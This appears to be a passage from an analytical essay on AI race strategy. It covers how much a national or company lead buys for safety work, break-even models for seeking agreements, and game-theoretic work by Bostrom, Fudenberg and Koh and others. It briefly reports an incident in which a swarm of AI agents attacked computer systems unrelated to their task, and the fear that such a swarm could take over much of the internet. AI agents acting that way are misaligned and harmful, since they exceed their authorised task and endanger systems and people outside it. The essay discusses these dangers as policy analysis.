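A few months of slowdown looks much less useful if the goal is a very small risk. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risk that small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that doing so would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up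 their work. Greenblatt's figures are compatible with this view, since they leave a 7% risk even with a ten-year slowdown.

### Getting ahead can use up time

A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, and the two have different effects on safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader could build a dangerous system in month 24 and its rival in month 33, a lead of nine months. If the leader speeds up and can build the system in month 18, its lead grows to 15 months, but the world has six fewer months to prepare for the first dangerous system. If chip controls instead delay the rival until month 39, the lead also grows to 15 months, but the world still has until month 24 to prepare.

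Speeding up still helps if safety work is more productive once the dangerous models exist. Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much, and that reasoning also supports racing to stronger models. Suppose a month of safety work before the leader has a dangerous system is worth half as much as a month afterwards. Between months 18 and 33, a leader that doesn't speed up gets six early months and nine late ones, worth 12 late months in total. A leader that speeds up gets 15 late months.

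That gain disappears if the rival reacts. If the leader's progress spurs the rival to finish in month 29 instead of month 33, the leader has only 11 months, one fewer than if it had never sped up. The rival could react by investing more or by copying what the leader has done.

Amodei acknowledges part of this problem when he says that the leading company can do more to raise safety standards across the industry, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He describes his strategy as adopting good practices that competitors then copy, often because they want to hire the same people. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

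In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies both to improve their practices and to race to superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can influence the others without being first, although less powerfully. If so, the need to set an example is a weak reason to be first, and the case for a lead depends mostly on the time it provides.

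### Will the leader stop?

In the race-to-the-precipice model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because finishing early brings it no benefit. In practice, a company that finishes early gets revenue sooner, and a government gets military power sooner. Each month of safety work delays these gains, so the leader may decide that its system is safe enough well before the lead is gone.

The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan could reveal a broken promise, but someone would still have to act on it. Lifland supports Amodei's further proposal to let governments block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He expects many disputed decisions because of the state of the science, but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

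A leader that wants to stop must also recognise when to do so. If it stops too early, it uses up its lead studying models too weak to teach it much, and if it stops too late, it may already have lost control. Aschenbrenner thinks that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, which would leave little time to notice the change. In the invented example, a leader with a nine-month lead that takes four months to realise its systems are dangerous has five months left before its rival can build the same thing. That is too short in the quarter of cases where it needs six months, and the leader has also been running dangerous systems for four months.

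A plan to race until the danger is clear requires the people in charge to agree on what counts as clear, ideally before the prospect of selling a new model can influence their judgment. Amodei already sees a clear warning in an incident from the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that a swarm with similar motives but greater abilities could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Others could see the same incident as a fixable mistake that did limited damage.

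### What happens when the lead runs out?

Suppose the leader does stop in time and spends all nine months on safety. In the invented example, there is still a 35% chance that it won't have a safe system. In that case, it would know that alignment needs either three years (57% likely) or ten (43%), and its rival would have caught up. The leader would have a strong reason to want an agreement but would no longer have the lead that was supposed to help it get one.

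Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely. This leaves open what Anthropic would do if alignment were possible but took ten years. If it continued, it would be building a system it knew was unsafe, but if it stopped alone, a less careful developer could finish first.

Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and show by pausing that it is serious. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. So Lifland accepts Aschenbrenner's idea of spending a lead, but only as a fallback. The drawback is that failed talks use up months that could have gone to safety work on more advanced models, unless researchers make good use of the pause.

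### How much lead does a slowdown use?

A slowdown can use up much less of a lead than its announced length suggests. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. Lifland models a generous version that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. He projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day waiting period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that these projections are very uncertain. A six-week delay to one pretraining run, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

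A country with a lead of several months could adopt rules of this kind and stay ahead, but it would gain only a little time for safety work. If alignment needs six extra months, the delay of 3.5 to 5 months isn't quite enough by itself, though researchers would also get to study each new model before it helped to build the next. Many proposed rules would slow a country even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. None of this shows that it could slow down for several years and keep its lead.

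A leader with more computing power may also be able to regain the months it spends on safety. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that America's real advantage is its computing power rather than its research lead of a few months. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

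Those two figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The American lab could then match its rival's speed with 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. If it used 57% for research, it would have twice as much research computing power as its rival and would advance about 1.4 times as fast. It would gain around five months of lead each year and have 43% left for safety and security.

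This suggests that a lead can be replenished as it is used, rather than being a fixed amount, which weakens Amodei's limit on how far democracies can slow down. But the calculation compares one American lab with one Chinese lab. The advantage would shrink if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, or if enough chips got past the export controls. More computing power for safety also doesn't help much if alignment depends on an idea that no amount of computation is likely to produce soon.

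### Theft, faster rivals and attacks

The leader's lead may be smaller than it thinks. In 2024, Aschenbrenner called it trivial for China to infiltrate American labs. He warned that China could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model able to do AI research and start its own intelligence explosion. If China then took fewer precautions, it could reach superintelligence first. Stopping for safety would give China time to overtake the leader.

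Parrack argues that the American lead is illusory in practice if a rival can take most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying research secrets or distilling models. He concludes that the United States should slow down, in part to improve its security. This is a good reply if the security work comes first, because a company that pauses for six months with poorly protected weights gives spies six more months to steal them.

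A rival can also catch up through its own research. If it is nine months behind and raises its research speed by 50%, it closes the gap in six months, which gives the leader just enough time to finish six months of safety work. If it raises its speed by 60%, it catches up before that work is done. Aschenbrenner himself expects the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it understands the stakes, and an American race for superintelligence is one of the things most likely to make it understand them.

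Any one of these problems can make the plan fail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the leader is willing to stop, an 80% chance that it recognises the right moment and a 70% chance that it keeps its lead long enough. If these are independent, the plan has about a 45% chance of working as intended. In the invented example, the nine-month lead then raises the chance of a safe system by 11 percentage points instead of 25. A three-year agreement would raise it by 45 points if it held. The agreement would therefore need only about a 25% chance of holding to do as well as the lead, provided that a broken agreement left the leader no worse off than having no lead.

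Aschenbrenner, like Katzke and Futerman, expects a rival to have a strong incentive to attack before the leader pulls permanently ahead. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues that an overwhelming American lead would make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

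Aschenbrenner hopes to prevent this by offering China a deal, and Noahpinion, an economics blog, shares Anthropic's view that a comfortable American lead would make China more cooperative. But Aschenbrenner would make the offer once an American victory was certain, and China has the most reason to attack shortly before that, while an attack could still change the result. China would also have to trust a rival that was about to become far stronger. An earlier offer would be more believable, because China could still respond if the United States broke its word. Chinese experts already see Amodei's plan as an attempt to combine cooperation with containment, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

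### Competitors at home

A company that slows down alone can use only its lead over its nearest rival, which may be another American company rather than a Chinese lab. Suppose the leading American company is three months ahead of the next one and nine months ahead of any Chinese lab. If it slows down alone, it can spend three months on safety before another American company overtakes it. In the invented example, that covers no more cases than having no lead at all. If all the American companies slow down together, they can spend nine months on safety and cover 65% of cases.

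So a country can use its lead for safety only if its companies act together. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht similarly says that almost as much risk remains if one major developer defects from an industry consensus. The companies would need to define what counts as slowing down and find a way to check compliance. They would also need the government to remove legal barriers to coordination and eventually to make the slowdown binding on any company that refused to join.

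Domestic competition also limits what a safety-minded company can achieve by racing. A lead of a few months over its American competitors gives it very little time for safety work unless they slow down too, and if the government can make them slow down, the company doesn't need to be ahead.

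## At what credence in hard alignment does racing stop paying?

A leader that doubts its lead is long enough can try to negotiate a slowdown, but if the talks fail, it may have lost its lead. Whether it should take that chance depends largely on how likely it thinks alignment is to be hard. The small model below illustrates this with invented numbers.

The leader either races or stops and seeks an agreement. Its credence (the probability it gives) that alignment is hard is *h*, and the chance that an agreement holds is *k*. An agreement that holds gives researchers enough time to make the system safe, so it is worth *u* whether or not alignment is hard. If the agreement fails, the leader has used up its lead and both sides race.

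To the leader, winning safely is worth 1, a safe win by its rival is worth 0.3, and a disaster is worth −*C*. A leader that races has an 80% chance of winning. If alignment isn't hard, the value of racing is therefore *R* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. If the leader races after a failed agreement instead, its chance of winning is 50%, and the value is *R*′ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. If alignment is hard, a race ends in disaster whoever wins.

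| | Alignment is not hard | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| The leader races | *R* = 0.86 | −*C* |
| The agreement holds | *u* = 0.7 | *u* = 0.7 |
| The agreement fails | *R*′ = 0.65 | −*C* |

Suppose that *C* is 0 and *k* is 0.5. If alignment isn't hard, seeking an agreement is worth 0.675 on average, which is 0.185 less than racing. If alignment is hard, racing is worth nothing and seeking an agreement is worth 0.35. The two choices are equally good when 0.185 × (1 − *h*) = 0.35 × *h*, which gives an *h* of 35%. In general, with *A* = *R* − (1 − *k*)*R*′, racing stops paying once

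*h* > (*A* − *ku*) ÷ (*A* + *kC*)

The right-hand side is the break-even credence. When an agreement is certain to hold, this credence is (*R* − *u*) ÷ (*R* + *C*), which has the same form as the crossover in Papenhausen's game. The table gives the break-even credence for other chances of agreement and costs of disaster.

| Chance that an agreement holds | *C* = 0 | *C* = 1 | *C* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
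| 5% | 86% | 71% | 30% |
| 20% | 59% | 37% | 9% |
| 50% | 35% | 18% | 4% |
| 90% | 21% | 10% | 2% |

Two people with the same credence in hard alignment can still disagree about racing if their values of *C* differ. At a credence of 50%, a leader with a *C* of 0 should seek an agreement if it has at least a 28% chance of holding. With a *C* of 1, a 12% chance is enough. At a credence of 20%, these thresholds rise to 93% and 44%, so someone who is fairly optimistic about alignment should seek an agreement only if it is very reliable or if they strongly fear disaster.

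### Why stopping alone doesn't pay

With no chance of agreement, the break-even credence is 100%, however bad a disaster would be. A leader that stops alone loses 0.21 if alignment isn't hard, because it gives up its lead. If alignment is hard, the leader gains nothing by stopping, because its rival builds the same dangerous system and causes the same disaster. Even a leader that is 99% sure alignment is hard therefore does slightly better by racing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes developers who fear catastrophe and race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem.

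Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result with a model in which two players choose when to deploy AGI. A firm considering a risky investment would normally wait longer if a mistake would cost it more. In Tan's model, waiting gives no protection, because a player that waits still suffers from the other's mistake. The harm from a catastrophe is the same whether a player deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. The model has what Tan calls a "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to be worse off for it, and this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

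The illustration also has a suicide region. With *C* at 1 and a 60% credence in hard alignment, racing is worth −0.26 and stopping alone is worth −0.34, so a leader with no hope of agreement races even though it expects a bad outcome. Racing has a negative value at any credence above 46%, and that threshold falls to 9% if *C* is 9.

Tan also argues that a smaller AI disaster wouldn't slow the race, since the winner would still take everything. This is right if the rival is certain to continue. But if there is any chance of agreement, a warning that raises *h* can change the leader's choice, and one that frightens both sides probably raises *k* as well. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, countries can hold back if the danger is great enough. Tan attributes this disagreement to timing, since they model countries that haven't started racing, while he takes the rival's acceleration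 as given.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader far enough ahead should pause even if its rival keeps racing. The model assumes that the leader can finish the safety work before the rival catches up, so this result doesn't apply when alignment is hard.

Stopping alone looks better if it changes what the rival does. *Against Racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a country that holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, partly because they have less reason to fear domination. If stopping had a 5% chance of leading the rival to stop too, the break-even credence would fall from 100% to 86%, or to 71% if *C* is 1. A halt might also slow a rival that learns from the leader's models. If China would need about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a unilateral halt could be enough in some of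 the cases that count as hard.

A leader can also share its safety research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Suppose a leader spends its lead on safety research and gives the results to its rival, which adds its own work, and this prevents disaster in one out of five cases where alignment is hard. Racing then stops being worthwhile at a credence of 62% if *C* is 0 and 39% if *C* is 1. This requires no agreement between the two, but the rival must use the research.

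### What a larger lead changes

A larger lead makes racing more attractive, partly because it raises the leader's chance of winning. With *k* at 0.5 and *C* at 0, raising that chance from 80% to 95% raises the break-even credence from 35% to 45%. A larger lead also lowers the leader's credence in hard alignment, because more safety work fits within the lead. Under the invented beliefs used earlier about how long alignment will take, that credence is 60% with a three-month lead and 35% with a nine-month lead.

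Suppose the three-month leader has a 65% chance of winning. Its break-even credence is 19%, far below its credence of 60%, so it should seek an agreement. The nine-month leader, with an 80% chance of winning, is almost exactly at the break-even point. A leader with 24 months and a 95% chance should race, since its credence is 35%, below its break-even point of 45%. All three hold the same beliefs about alignment. A country that gains a lead may therefore lose interest in an agreement without learning anything new about the danger.

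The break-even credence rises with the size of the lead, partly because a leader that is further ahead gives up better prospects from racing, even if the agreement holds, and partly because it has more to lose if talks fail. If failed talks cut its chance of winning from 95% to 80%, rather than to 50%, the break-even credence would fall back to 35%. Short talks with a firm deadline could therefore appeal to a leader that would refuse a long pause.

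The example also overstates the value of racing because it counts the same months twice, as time for safety work and as part of the lead. A leader that spends six of its nine months on safety has only three left, so its chance of winning falls below 80%. If it were 60% in those cases, the average value of racing when alignment isn't hard would fall from 0.86 to 0.81. The break-even credence would then be 27%, and the nine-month leader should clearly negotiate.

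### How much depends on the agreement?

*Against Racing to AGI* starts from payoffs that advocates of racing might accept and changes them in three steps. The numbers below are one side's payoffs.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
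| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third row, a side does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore makes racing the better choice. Only the last row is an assurance game, in which a side should hold back if it is more than one-third sure that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but that order supports restraint only in the last row.

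That step raises the value of mutual restraint on the grounds that countries could cooperate on safety research, verification and enforcement. In the terms of the illustration, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for a higher *u* but don't try to estimate *k*, the chance that an agreement holds. Raising *u* from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the break-even credence from 35% to 16% if *k* is 50%, but only from 86% to 81% if *k* is 5%. A reader who thinks agreement is nearly impossible can therefore accept most of *Against Racing to AGI* and still want to race.

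The paper's first step, adding the dangers of a race, is a stronger argument against such a reader, because most of those dangers remain even if alignment is easy. Someone could use an obedient AGI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, or rapid changes could together cause society to collapse. People could also gradually hand over control to AI systems because competitors were doing so. Suppose that these dangers give any race a 20% chance of ending as badly as a loss of control, and that a working agreement avoids them. With *k* at 0.5, the break-even credence falls from 35% to 18%. An agreement that covered only alignment would have a smaller effect, since most of these dangers could arise long after the first AGI.

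Rendall and colleagues give the risk of war more attention. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. Each could also fear that the other was about to gain a permanent lead. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country's leaders would attack a nuclear power over a project they regard as science fiction, unless an intelligence explosion was visibly under way. If racing from a clear lead carried a 10% chance of a war as bad as a loss of control, and a race between equals carried no chance of one, the break-even credence would be 22%.

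Racing could also make hard alignment more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They add that tests for dangerous behaviour do little good if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them. The illustration uses the same *h* for both choices when alignment work starts, which may make racing look better than it is.

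### Does the harm of a rival's win favour racing?

Advocates of racing reply that losing the race could be as bad as a disaster. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable but respond that an American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

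Fearing the rival more doesn't always favour racing, because a leader that races can lose. The table gives the break-even credence when *C* is 0. In the first row, a rival's safe win is no better than a disaster.

| Value of a rival's safe win | *k* = 20% | *k* = 50% | *k* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 36% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Fear of the rival favours racing when an agreement would probably fail, because a failed agreement raises the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 50%. But if an agreement would probably hold, that fear is a reason to sign it, since a working agreement removes the rival's 20% chance of winning. At a *k* of 50%, the two effects nearly cancel.

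The racing side has a better argument if it also thinks an agreement with such a rival would be worth little. If a rival's win is worth 0 and *u* is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the break-even credence rises to 75%, 55% and 40% in the three columns. A government might set *u* this low if it expected its rival to use the pause to build up its army, or if it thought enforcing the pause would require oppressive surveillance at home.

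Advocates also argue that time alone won't solve alignment. Amodei's point is that researchers learn little from weak models, and *Against Racing to AGI* mentions the argument that strong models can do alignment research themselves. A long halt might therefore achieve much less than the illustration assumes. If an agreement lasted three years and then ended in disaster whenever alignment work was unfinished, it would allow enough time in 57% of the cases that are hard for the nine-month leader, and the break-even credence would rise from 35% to 48%. This is a good reason to prefer pacing to a complete halt, since an agreement could let researchers study strong models while preventing a race to build stronger ones.

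### The risk of a broken deal

A rival might also sign an agreement and secretly keep working. The leader would then lose its whole lead and perhaps fall behind. The next table shows how the break-even credence depends on the leader's position after a failed agreement, with *C* at 0 and a rival's safe win worth 0.3.

| Chance of winning after a failed agreement | *k* = 20% | *k* = 50% | *k* = 90% |
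|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no loss) | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 70% | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 20% | 72% | 45% | 23% |

If a failed agreement leaves the leader no worse off, the chance that it holds doesn't matter, because the leader can still race as before. The racing side is therefore right to focus on what happens after a deal breaks. But inspectors can help even if they can't make a deal last. At a *k* of 20%, catching a violation early enough to preserve a 70% chance of winning lowers the break-even credence from 59% to 39%. Raising *k* to 50% without improving detection would lower it from 59% to 35%.

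Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it will do. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply a processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the two gave different outputs. Inspectors would also take apart a sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of a thousand compromised devices at that stage. These measures would do little about ordinary chips a country had already hidden, so Aarne and Petrie would add a registry of chip factories and data centres and rely on intelligence agencies to look for violations.

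Threats might also make an agreement hold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect countries to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence, and to bomb it as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether to support this. If projects become resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles is left, and a country might fire them because it wrongly believes its rival is cheating. Better algorithms would also eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

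If threats raise *k* from 20% to 50% but one in five failures leads to a war as bad as a disaster, the break-even credence falls from 59% to 42%. It would fall to 35% if the threats carried no risk of war. Deterrence can therefore be worth some risk of war, but unlike ordinary inspection, it makes failure worse.

### What does a delay cost?

The value of an agreement also depends on how long people must wait for the benefits of AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, he supposes that it lowers death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching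 increases life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *p* below 97%. The break-even formula gives the same threshold with *k* = 1, *C* = 0, *R* = 1,400 and *u* = 40. Bostrom's threshold is so high because the alternative to launching is to give up superintelligence forever. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Most proposed agreements would only delay superintelligence. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. The table applies those assumptions to delays that make the launch completely safe.

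| Length of delay | Value compared with a safe launch now | Risk above which the delay is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 2% |
| 3 years | 93% | 7% |
| 10 years | 79% | 21% |
| 30 years | 49% | 51% |
| Forever | 3% | 97% |

Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore accept a ten-year delay to remove a 25% risk of extinction. Bostrom's 97% figure counts against a permanent ban but has little bearing on an effective agreement that lasts a few years.

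Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk gradually. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year improves the odds of a safe launch by enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate afterwards and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, his formulas imply launching once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

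If each year of work removes 10% of the remaining risk, the launch should come when the risk has fallen to about 19%. The threshold is about 3% if each year removes half the remaining risk, and 69% if it removes only 1%. For an initial risk of 50%, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a wait of 9.4 years at the 10% rate, 3.9 years at the 50% rate and no wait at the 1% rate. Slower safety progress favours a longer delay up to a point, beyond which waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. However, if the risk is close enough to certain, never launching is best, as with an initial risk of 99% and no safety progress.

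These results leave out future generations, whose interests Bostrom sets aside for later work. If their loss made extinction nine times as bad as a safe launch is good for people alive today, *C* would be 9, measured in units of that launch's value, and the 97% threshold would fall to 10%. Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, describes the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His description fits the paper's opening calculation better than its later ones, which often favour waiting several years when the risk is high.

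Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. In his main examples, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year and more slowly after that. The best pause often lasts about 1.3 years, until progress drops below the 25% rate.

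A leader could take this pause alone if its lead were long enough. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says that whoever leads is only a few months ahead, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but he worries that it could become permanent, drive work into secret military projects, or let better chips and algorithms accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. If the American and Chinese projects are level when dangerous systems are close, he suggests that both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

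## What changes when the race is played out over time?

In a single-round model, rivals can't respond to each other's restraint or cheating, which is much of what makes agreements work. Real developers choose whether to race or cooperate again with every new AI system, and they watch each other closely. A developer that would gain in the short term by breaking an agreement may still keep it because its rival can respond later.

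Abraham and colleagues extend the RAND game to many rounds. In each round, each country chooses the baseline or the accelerated pace, and AGI may arrive, which ends the game. One way to keep an agreement is a grim trigger strategy, in which each country stays at the baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good.

Ignore for now whatever the countries earn before AGI arrives. A country that cheats has an advantage for only one round, because its rival then accelerates too. But it has started a race, so it will bear the shared cost *c* whenever AGI comes. The agreement therefore holds if

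*c* > chance that AGI arrives this round × gain from accelerating alone

With a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the expected gain from cheating falls to 0.2, so neither country wants to cheat. Inspectors still have to catch violations fairly quickly. If a violation goes unnoticed for six rounds, AGI has a 47% chance of arriving in that time, and the agreement barely holds. With seven rounds, the chance is 52%, and the agreement fails.

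Cooperation may also fail as AGI gets close. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival fixed, but if both countries come to think AGI will probably arrive in the next round, they have little future cooperation left to protect. It would be even worse if they knew which round was the last. Both would accelerate in that round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the one before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement would fail from the start.

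Income earned before AGI arrives can matter more than AGI itself. At a 10% chance per round, the countries can expect nine rounds before AGI arrives, so small differences in income per round add up. If accelerating earns each country 0.1 more per round, whether or not its rival does the same, the agreement in the example breaks. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is stable over a long race if countries earn more by holding back together than by accelerating together. That condition is doubtful in an industry whose customers pay for better models.

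### A safety line that moves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, makes the opposite assumption, that both firms earn more profit when both progress faster. At every moment, each of the two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.

Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, more than 0 but less than 1, and sets a safety line for AI capability. There is no risk while the leading firm is at or below this line. When it is above the line, both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time), which can grow as the leading firm gets further above the line. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms that pace stay on the line by advancing at speed *g*.

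At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half. If a unit of time is ten years, a firm's own progress adds about 20% a year to its profits and its rival's subtracts about 10%. Profits therefore grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and about 5% if both pace. Racing adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth but brings the risk of disaster.

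To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the safety line worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. Joint pacing is at least as good for the firms as joint racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra growth from racing, 0.5 per decade or 5% a year. The effective hazard in the example is higher, at 0.9 per decade or 9% a year, so pacing is better. With profits discounted at 30% a year, pacing together is worth 4.00 years of a firm's current profits, and racing together is worth 3.45. At a constant hazard of 9% a year, the race would have a 59% chance of ending in disaster within ten years.

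### When will firms actually pace?

Firms that would all be better off pacing may still race, as they do in an assurance game. To find out when pacing is an equilibrium, Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, what it does depends on where the two firms are:

- If the firms are level, they race up to the safety line and then advance along it together. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up.
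- If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up, while the leader chooses whether to wait for it.

In the pacing strategy, the follower races to catch up while the leader waits. This adds no risk, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. If the follower went more slowly, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait at all.

The equilibrium depends on two cutoffs:

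| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition under which pacing is better than racing. A firm level with its rival can always get at least the value of a joint race by racing, so it won't accept less.

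The upper cutoff depends on whether a leader would slow down for a rival that never does. When both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but is harmed less by its rival's growth. A leader that slows down alone gives up the same growth without that benefit, so it loses 10% a year by slowing down instead of 5%. The range in which both strategies are equilibria is therefore wider when rivals do each other more harm.

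Suppose the leader is on the safety line, one year of full-speed development ahead of its rival. If it slows to half speed, its rival catches up in two years. If both then pace, waiting is worth 3.70 years of profits to the leader, more than the 3.45 it gets by racing. But if the rival keeps racing after it catches up, waiting is worth only 3.40. The leader should therefore wait only if it expects its rival to slow down after catching up.

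These strategies depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also allow firms to respond to each other's past behaviour, for example with a grim trigger, under which a single false alarm would start a permanent race. Up to the upper cutoff, the more forgiving pacing strategy makes permanent pacing possible in exactly the same cases as the grim trigger, so firms in that range don't need the harsher threat.

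Cooperation based on past behaviour can also be less safe than pacing. If a firm's progress raises its profits fast enough to outweigh both discounting and the hazard, the two firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development. Both may therefore prefer an agreement that is not the safest one.

### How large a lead will the leader give up?

A leader that waits eventually loses its whole lead. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas let us calculate the longest lead it would give up. The table keeps the example's other values and assumes that the leader starts on the safety line and that the hazard is constant above it.

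| Hazard per year | Longest lead the leader will give up |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 5 months |
| 7% | 12 months |
| 8% | 21 months |
| 9% | 2.9 years |
| 10% | Any |

A leader with a longer lead than this races forever, even though its rival would be willing to pace after catching up. A large lead therefore makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model it makes the leader more willing to pause. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues' race ends when somebody wins the prize, while Fudenberg and Koh's has no final prize and being ahead is worth something every year. Roussel and colleagues' result is more relevant if the first superintelligence will settle the contest, and Fudenberg and Koh's fits companies that expect to keep competing for customers.

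Firms can also start pacing too late. In the same example, with a hazard of 9%, two firms that are level with each other and already above the safety line will pause only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because their existing systems would remain dangerous during the pause and their profits would stop growing, and these losses would outweigh the benefit of eventually becoming safe.

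Fudenberg and Koh count only firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### What moves the boundaries?

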